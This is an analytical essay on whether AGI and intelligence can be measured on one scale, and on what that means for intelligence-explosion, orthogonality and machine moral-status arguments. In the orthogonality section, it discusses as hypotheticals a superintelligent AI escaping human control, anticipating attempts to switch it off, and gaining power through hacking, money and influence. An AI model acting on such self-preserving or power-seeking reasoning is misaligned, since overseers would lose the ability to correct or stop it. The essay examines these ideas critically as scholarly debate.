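In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues mathematically that generality is relative. The paper defines AGI by nine conditions, including breadth, adaptation to new tasks, robustness and realistic confidence. An agent can meet these conditions only relative to a set of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring, and a budget of time and other resources. In Majumdar's view, calling a system AGI without specifying all four is not a definite claim.

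That is a useful demand, but several of Majumdar's theorems show less than they seem to. In one, Majumdar proves that the same agent can be AGI under one set of task probabilities and not under another, by giving all the probability first to a task the agent does well and then to one it does badly. Nobody would test generality with a single task, so the proof doesn't show that two sensible tests would give different results.

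Majumdar also states that "arbitrarily small" changes in the probabilities can make an agent lose its generality, as long as it fails at something. This need not be true if the definition allows some failures. For example, if the definition allows an agent to fail on 5 per cent of tasks and the agent fails on 1 per cent, it loses its generality only if more than 4 per cent of the probability moves onto tasks that it fails. A related theorem about robustness has a similar flaw, because its proof works only if the definition allows no failures.

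Another theorem is meant to rule out AGI that doesn't depend on the probabilities used to weight the tasks. The theorem is that an agent's lowest possible average across all weightings is its score on its weakest task. But then an agent that is good at every task passes under any weighting. For example, an agent with scores of 90, 80 and 70 always averages at least 70.

Finally, Majumdar argues that no program can decide for every agent whether it is AGI, so an AI can't reliably certify itself or its successors. The argument uses Rice's theorem, according to which no program can answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of all programs. But the theorem relies on programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited resources. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle run any such agent on all of them until the agent's resources ran out.

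Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive are category errors. A forecaster can avoid the error by naming the test.

### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do name a test. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten areas from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities and gave each a tenth of the total, so that a score of 100 per cent means AGI. They scored two of OpenAI's models:

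| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

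The total depends heavily on the weights. If we count only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, GPT-5 scores 97 per cent and looks close to human level. If we count only the three kinds of memory, it scores 27 per cent. But GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten areas, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable and that the total can mislead. A system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in a simple average, a high score in one area can hide a zero in another. Multiplying the ten scores would prevent this, but both models would then get zero. Hendrycks and colleagues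 compare the mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits multiplication better than the addition they chose.

The list of areas is also a choice. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of the human theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. A machine could therefore score 100 per cent without being able to pick up a cup. They reasonably wanted to measure the mind rather than sensors or limbs, but they still gave hearing 10 per cent of the score while leaving out touch.

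In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the project's website, so we can't use the models' scores to judge how close current systems are.

### Levels and profiles

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues introduced in 2023, classifies AI systems by how they compare with skilled adults and by whether their abilities are narrow or general. It gives no total score. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls the Virtuoso level "Exceptional". AlphaGo was a Virtuoso at a narrow task, while the general systems of 2024 reached only "Emerging", the level below Competent.

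Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), propose several levels of generality instead of two. But any scheme that requires a system to do well on *most* tasks depends on how we count tasks. Suppose a system passes reading, writing and arithmetic but fails vision and movement, so it passes three tasks out of five. If we divide vision into colour, depth, motion and faces, the same system passes only three out of eight.

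Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) extended DeepMind's approach in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their framework has ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The resulting profile shows the percentage of people a system outperforms in each faculty, without weighting the faculties against each other.

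One of their example profiles is above the human median in all ten faculties, which is rare among people. If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, which is about normal for human mental tests, only one person in eleven would be above the median in all ten. A system exactly at the median in every faculty would be better than one person in eleven at everything and worse than another one in eleven at everything. Whether it ranked above or below the other nine would depend on how the faculties were weighted.

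Another of their profiles is far more decisive because it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. At most 10 per cent of people can be in the top 1 per cent for at least one of the ten, so the system would dominate at least 90 per cent of people, however the faculties correlate.

Weights are still necessary within each faculty. A score for memory, for instance, has to combine memory for facts, events and skills, and Burnell and colleagues say there are many ways to calculate it. Their published profiles are also hypothetical, because good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition are scarce.

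### Is human intelligence general?

Yann LeCun thinks human intelligence isn't general. Two months after he disputed this with Demis Hassabis, he and his co-authors published a paper developing his argument, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that humans are good at what mattered for survival and can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player ever, but he is good at chess only by human standards, since ordinary computers can beat him easily.

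Hassabis had answered the point about chess in his original reply, which The Decoder quotes. He found it amazing that humans, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, could invent chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. He argued that brains can in theory learn anything computable because, like large AI models, they are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program.

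Goldfeder and colleagues reply, correctly, that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, a rule might answer yes or no to every string of 30 zeros and ones. Nearly all such rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise about a billion answers, which would take 34 years at one answer per second without a break.

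But hardly anyone needs to learn a rule without a pattern, so this isn't much of a limitation. Hassabis's argument would also apply to a home computer from 1985, which is a Turing machine apart from its limited memory, yet nobody thinks it has general intelligence. Running any program you are given is much easier than working out which program you need. It seems more relevant that people can learn many things evolution never prepared them for, such as calculus. Whether this range is wide enough to call "general" is mostly a choice of words.

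LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about current systems than about where machines could end up. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes LeCun's prediction that machines will one day outdo people "in all domains where humans are intelligent", which is very close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis considered current systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI. But in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he sounds much more optimistic, while LeCun suggests that today's language models aren't intelligent at all, because intelligence is what you use when you don't already know the answer.

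Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks they can't. They would measure it by how fast it learns. They expect specialists to outperform generalists when resources are limited, so they don't think the same AI should predict protein structures and fold laundry. If a system learned every human task faster and better than people do, we could rank it above them without weighting the tasks. Comparing two systems that each learned different tasks faster would require weights. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful.

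### When the weights hardly matter

If abilities correlate strongly, most weightings give similar rankings. Suppose every pair of ten standardized tests correlates at 0.5. If one judge averages the first five tests and another averages the last five, their results correlate at about 0.83, even though they have no test in common.

We can split the variance of each score into 0.5 that all the tests share and 0.5 that is specific to the test. When a judge averages five tests, the shared part stays at 0.5, but the specific parts partly cancel out and fall to 0.5 ÷ 5 = 0.1. The two averages therefore correlate at 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. If the scores follow a bell curve, we can also calculate how often the judges would disagree about which of two randomly chosen test-takers is better:

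| Correlation between tests | Correlation between the two averages | Pairs the judges rank differently |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 (about the level in people) | 0.83 | 19% |
| 0.73 (Ilić and Gignac's language models) | 0.93 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 7% |

These judges are an extreme case. Judges who used all ten tests but weighted them somewhat differently would disagree less often. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is much weaker when we compare one person with another, or one language model with another, unless the two are close in ability.

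It still applies when we compare a person with a language model. The correlations in the table hold within one population and, as with two species, they don't settle comparisons between populations. Many models beat most people at hard science questions but lose to them at abstract puzzles. Two judges, one who cares about science and one who cares about puzzles, would disagree about nearly every such pair, however strong the correlations are among people or among models.

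### Better at everything people care about

A system that was better than people at everything they care about would rank above them however those things were weighted. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines superhuman AGI in nearly this way for games. The machine must outperform a human player in at least one game and never be outperformed in any, and experts must never judge its play below average.

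A few exceptions wouldn't make much difference. Suppose a machine is 40 points ahead of people in most domains and 20 points behind in the rest. People would rank higher overall only if the exceptions had more than two-thirds of the total weight. Anyone who chose those weights would have to argue that most of what people use their minds for hardly matters.

Whether one mind dominates another depends on what counts as a single task. Suppose an AI system reads 99 per cent of X-rays correctly and a doctor reads 95 per cent. If the doctor correctly reads even one X-ray that the system misreads, neither dominates the other when each X-ray counts as a separate task. To say that the system is better at reading X-rays, we have to average over them, which means deciding whether a missed tumour counts the same as a missed fracture. This matters especially for strange intelligences, because they make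 mistakes that people wouldn't.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a machine will ever outperform us at virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI's architecture differs from ours. This prediction could be wrong even if there is no correct way to weight different abilities.

### Shrinking gaps

Some examples of AI weakness are out of date. In 2023 Schwitzgebel found that GPT-4 didn't seem to realise that a hot skillet would be cool by the next day. Current models answer such questions easily. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's 2026 paper mentions counting, which models can now do reliably in many cases by writing and running a short program. Whether that counts as the model's own ability is debatable. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting a model with what its tools can do to saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They would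 test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give people the same tools.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also mention everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 for vision and GPT-5 scored 4, which was still far from human level. Dexterity seems to be their most durable example. LeCun said in December 2025 that robots still couldn't do what any cat can do.

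Unpredictable errors also persist. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studied this in a small artificial task with known rules. To predict what came next, a network had to calculate sums it had not been directly taught to calculate. It learned to calculate some of these sums better than others, which explained part of its uneven performance on the main task.

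As the gaps shrink, people become less likely to keep an advantage at anything they care about. But famous failures are a biased sample, because developers read about them and fix them. A model's performance on weaknesses nobody has published is better evidence. Closing many gaps also doesn't show that one general ability has grown, since developers may have fixed each weakness separately.

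## What changes in arguments about superintelligence and moral status?

Philosophers have argued that intelligent machines will design ever more intelligent ones, that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that intelligence gives a being moral standing. If the intelligence of people and machines can't be measured on a single scale, each argument either fails or has to rely on something more specific than intelligence.

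### Where a scale enters Good's argument

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion has five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine will be able to design a better machine than any that people can design. Since people designed it, that includes a machine better than itself.
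4. The same reasoning applies to the new machine, and to each one after it.
5. So there will be an explosion of intelligence that leaves people far behind.

Most of the argument for superintelligence needs only comparisons of who is better at what, but its conclusion also needs the improvements to be large enough. If successive machines scored 50, 75, 87.5 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 100, every machine would outscore its predecessor but none would reach 100.

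*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) makes explicit that arguments about superintelligence depend on how much more intelligent one system is than another. It defines superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In one version of the argument, each machine exceeds its designer by at least a fixed ratio. If the ratio is 1.1 and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough. But if the gains halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent to 2.5 per cent and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. Chalmers therefore relies on a *proportionality thesis*: whenever machines become more intelligent, their skill at designing other intelligent machines grows in proportion.

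Whether an increase is proportionate depends on the scale. Suppose each machine scores twice as high as its designer, giving scores of 2, 4, 8 and 16. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100 per cent to 50 and then 33. Chalmers accepts that if his argument works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one. He answers that only measures that fit our intuitions count, but intuitions about which mind is more intelligent seldom settle how much more intelligent it is.

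Bostrom's model in *Superintelligence* has the same problem. Thorstad explains in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that Bostrom divides the effort spent improving a system by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. Nobody can tell whether recalcitrance is rising or falling without knowing whether the units are equal.

Some claims about intelligence explosions don't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) compares exponential growth with growth that reaches infinity on a particular date. On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes a straight line, but the other kind still reaches infinity on the same date. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field literally expects infinite growth. He shows that it would require the *generation time*, the time from one machine to its successor,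 to shrink rapidly towards zero. Researchers can measure generation time in weeks, without measuring intelligence.

A *speed explosion* doesn't require a scale of intelligence either. Suppose machine researchers need two years of subjective time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process at some point, though Chalmers thinks human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near them.

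### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs only the following:

- There is some capacity, G, that amplifies itself. More G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G.
- We can create systems that have more G than we do.
- There is a capacity we care about, H, that rises when G rises far enough.

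G might be programming ability and H some kind of reasoning. If people can write a program that programs better than they do, and that program can do the same, programming ability explodes and the reasoning ability rises with it. The link to H can also be indirect. For example, skilled designers aren't especially happy, but they might be better at creating happy systems.

This version meets the objection that intelligence is not one thing, but it still needs a scale. To prove that G explodes, Chalmers assigns numbers to it and compares their ratios. He therefore needs a scale for only a single ability, which is much easier to provide than one scale for all abilities. Whether G and H are linked is then a question of fact. Language models that are good at programming do tend to be good at other tests, but robots still lag in dexterity, so an explosion in programming ability might not bring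 one in plumbing. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people or machines may choose not to build the next machine.

Recent models of AI progress often leave intelligence out in another way. Ord describes one that assumes AI can already do research as well as people, and tracks only how much research it does per unit of computing power. This quantity has a true zero, and its multiples are meaningful, since doubling it is like doubling the number of researchers. But Ord points out that this produces an "efficiency explosion", and that no one has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

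*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Tadepalli argues that neither can replace the other. In a model with only one quantity, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

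In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires high enough returns on both efficiency and capability. Efficiency alone isn't enough because the tasks that AI can't do delay the rest, and capability alone isn't enough because it spreads the same computing power over more tasks. A return of 1 on efficiency means that the supply of automated research labour doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, where anything above 1 is enough, and an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of his simulations. He notes that the general level of AI technology "has no natural units", but the two returns don't need such units because they compare rates of growth.

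His result is uncertain, but it shows that someone can argue for an intelligence explosion, and estimate its chances, without a single scale of intelligence. He still needs a measure of capability, and he uses METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is willing to assume that general intelligence exists and that machines could approach the human level. He doubts that their intelligence would then grow as fast, and for as long, as an explosion requires. He has five objections:

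1. An explosion is an extraordinary claim and needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.
3. One bottleneck can slow everything. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the whole program can never run more than ten times as fast.
4. Growth runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
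5. Huge increases in computing power have brought much smaller increases in performance.

Recent models of an explosion already include the second objection. Tadepalli assumes that ideas get harder to find, and asks whether AI adds research effort quickly enough to compensate. His model also includes bottlenecks from tasks that AI can't do, but leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that self-improvement would fizzle out if more thinking can't make up for a lack of computing power. These objections leave an explosion possible, but make it depend on numbers that nobody knows well.

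The fifth objection depends on the choice of scale as much as the argument it opposes. Thorstad cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. In chess and Go, the researchers measured gains in Elo points, a logarithmic measure of playing strength. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 400 Elo points, playing strength grows in proportion to computing power, because 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in strength.

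Thorstad's argument is stronger when he asks what the other side means by intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence grows in proportion has to identify a sense in which computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and then explain why intelligence in that sense would bring enormous power.

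Thorstad also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design things. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose slightly greater design ability made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Chalmers could restrict his argument to design ability, as his second version allows. But then Turing's computers would need some design ability of their own, and it isn't obvious that they had any. Nor is it obvious that Turing was only slightly better at design than the average person. Thorstad adds that one example from the early days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, can't show that returns will stay high.

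*rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper that Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to such criticism, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. In the comments, Davidson imagines copying a talented researcher named Ava. A company that hired more people would soon run out of good ones, but every copy would be as good as Ava. A critic replies that the copies would all share her blind spots. The critic seems right that a thousand copies wouldn't be as useful as a thousand different researchers, though they could still do a great deal of work.

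A weak feedback loop already exists, since AI companies report that AI speeds up their research. But *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that even if AI systems get better at making improvements for a few generations, progress won't necessarily keep accelerating. A large gain in one generation may not make the next one arrive sooner.

### Can any intelligence have any goal?

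Machines far more capable than people might use their abilities well, but in *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom warns against counting on this. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want, so a brilliant machine's only goal could be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't need intelligence to be a single scale, although he pictures intelligence and goals as two axes of a graph. We could replace the intelligence axis with a list of abilities and hold that almost any combination of them could serve almost any goal. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

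The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have raised a different problem with the word. They set out the usual argument that AI threatens human survival roughly as follows:

1. AI may become superintelligent, and people would then lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So AI that people can't control may pursue a goal that is disastrous for them.

Müller and Cannon think the first premise is about *general* intelligence, the broad kind that people have, which includes the ability to think about which goals are worth pursuing. They think the second is about *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal one already has. The conclusion doesn't follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and if it keeps one meaning, they think at least one premise is false.

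We can test this by using one meaning at a time in both premises. In the general sense, the second premise is open to doubt, because a mind that can question its goals might give up the bad ones. Thorstad similarly mentions that greater general intelligence might bring better moral reasoning. Pearce includes moral understanding in his definition of superintelligence.

A mind that can question a goal doesn't have to abandon it. A con man may follow every step of a moral argument and remain unmoved. Bostrom appeals to David Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but adds that his orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it, because some desires could be strong enough to override whatever motivation beliefs provide. An agent also has a practical reason to keep its goals. An agent that wants to count grains of sand can foresee that fewer will get counted if it stops wanting to.

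If intelligence is meant in the instrumental sense, the second premise is nearly true by definition, but the first needs support. Müller and Cannon doubt that instrumental intelligence would amount to superintelligence. But Bostrom's instrumental intelligence covers prediction and planning in general, including predicting what people will do, rather than a narrow skill like chess. A machine with enough of it could anticipate attempts to switch it off, and could predict people's moral objections without sharing them. Bostrom argues that even if fully understanding morality would make any mind behave well, a machine could lack that understanding and still be very powerful.

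The charge doesn't defeat the argument, but it means that its defenders have to use "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout and show that instrumental skill is enough to escape human control. They also need evidence that harmful goals are likely. The orthogonality thesis implies only that such goals are possible, and companies train their AI systems to have particular goals, not random ones. Müller and Cannon accept that instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

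### Dangerous whatever we call it

People who worry about superintelligence often argue that it doesn't matter whether the word "intelligent" applies to machines. Chalmers writes that if systems produce apparently superintelligent outputs, they will transform the world whether or not they are "truly conscious or intelligent". For example, a machine that can break into any computer network is dangerous even if it doesn't count as intelligent.

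In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, Scott Alexander defends the word "intelligence" against the complaint that arguments about an intelligence explosion depend on Platonism, here the belief in a perfect essence of intelligence. He sees ordinary concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72. Grip strength in people's two hands correlates at 0.76, and nobody thinks that calling one person stronger than another requires believing in an essence of strength.

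He then imagines a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become even stronger. In the same way, people became intelligent enough to invent writing, which made later generations more capable, and to add iodine to their diets, which raised IQs by a few points. If AI becomes better than people at designing computer chips, it can help build larger AI systems.

The examples show that a feedback loop makes sense without an exact definition of intelligence, but not that the loop would continue. For that, the person who took the steroids would need another box with a tighter lid and something even more useful inside. Alexander agrees that his argument shows only that an explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen.

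He also concedes that although Einstein was more intelligent than a toddler, we can't necessarily say whether Einstein was more intelligent than Beethoven. Multiples such as "a thousand times more intelligent" are hard to justify if intelligence is only a set of correlations between abilities. And if those correlations are weaker in machines than in people, we can't infer from a machine's skill at mathematics that it would be good at persuasion.

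Someone who argues from abilities instead has to name them and show what they could do. Thorstad mentions an argument by Joe Carlsmith that relies on hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons rather than godlike general intelligence. Thorstad thinks this is an improvement but leaves more to prove, since financial disasters and misfired weapons fall far short of ending humanity. Slower progress would also give people and rival AI systems more time to respond. Arguing this way is harder, but researchers can test many of these abilities directly, which they can't do with superintelligence.

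### Intelligence and moral standing

The same machines might also have *moral standing*, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. A stone has none, so kicking it wrongs nobody unless it belongs to someone. Philosophers have proposed two main accounts of what gives a being moral standing.

On one account, rational capacities matter most. Immanuel Kant held that rational beings have a dignity that mere things lack because rational beings can choose their own ends and act on principles. This account explains why we ask people for consent and hold them to their promises. But babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities plainly matter even though they may lack these capacities, and the account does not easily explain why.

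On the other account, moral status depends on *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote of animals that the question is not whether they can reason or talk but "Can they suffer?" By this standard babies and mice have moral status, but a machine that reasoned superbly and felt nothing would not.

If intelligence has no single scale, moral status based on rational capacity can't rise with intelligence in any definite way. For example, a six-year-old can rank above a language model under one definition of intelligence and below it under another. Hardly anyone would use intelligence scores to decide which of them to rescue from a fire.

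Most defenders of this view don't want a ranking. John Rawls compared having the relevant capacity to being inside a circle, where points near the edge are inside just as much as the centre is. A threshold like this avoids ranking, but its defenders still have to choose which capacities it includes. In people, making plans, understanding reasons and having aims of one's own nearly always occur together, but a machine might have the first two without the third. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are more generous to machines, arguing that if intelligence matters in itself, one could have a morally significant kind of it without thinking like a person.

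The view that moral status depends on sentience can keep its principle, but intelligence becomes less reliable evidence of sentience. We can't observe an animal's feelings directly, so people often take flexible learning and problem solving as signs of them, as they do with octopuses. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that these abilities might not go with feelings in strange intelligences. A system trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it has ever felt any. We could therefore protect a brilliant machine that feels nothing or ignore a simple one that suffers.

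Sentience may not have a single scale either. In 2020 Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton proposed five dimensions of animal consciousness, including the richness of perception, the richness of pleasure and pain, and the sense of self. They argued that one species could be higher than another on some dimensions and lower on others. Anyone who wants to give more moral weight to "more conscious" beings would then have to decide how much each dimension counts, as with intelligence.

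One argument for machine rights does not require ranking beings on any scale. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) hold that if one being deserves moral consideration and another doesn't, they must differ in some relevant way. Some possible AI systems would not differ from people in any relevant way, whatever those ways turn out to be, so they would deserve similar consideration. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that we would probably owe such systems more than we owe strangers, because we made them.

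The argument works equally well for Kant's followers and Bentham's, but it applies only to machines that resemble us in whatever respects matter, so it can't settle what we owe to machines with very different minds. It also doesn't rule out people designing a machine's goals for their own convenience. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, are especially concerned that people may create AI that is as sophisticated as a person but has a built-in desire to sacrifice itself cheerfully for its makers. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the machine's intelligence would not prevent this.

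Very strange minds could also be a problem for moral theories designed around human lives. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, considers AI persons who deserve fully equal rights but live very differently from us. Some might be "utility monsters", who gain so much from harming others that maximising total welfare would require us to let them. Others might divide and merge at will, which is a problem for theories of individual rights that depend on counting individuals. If such a person split into a thousand copies on election day and merged again that night, officials would have to decide whether to count one vote or a thousand.
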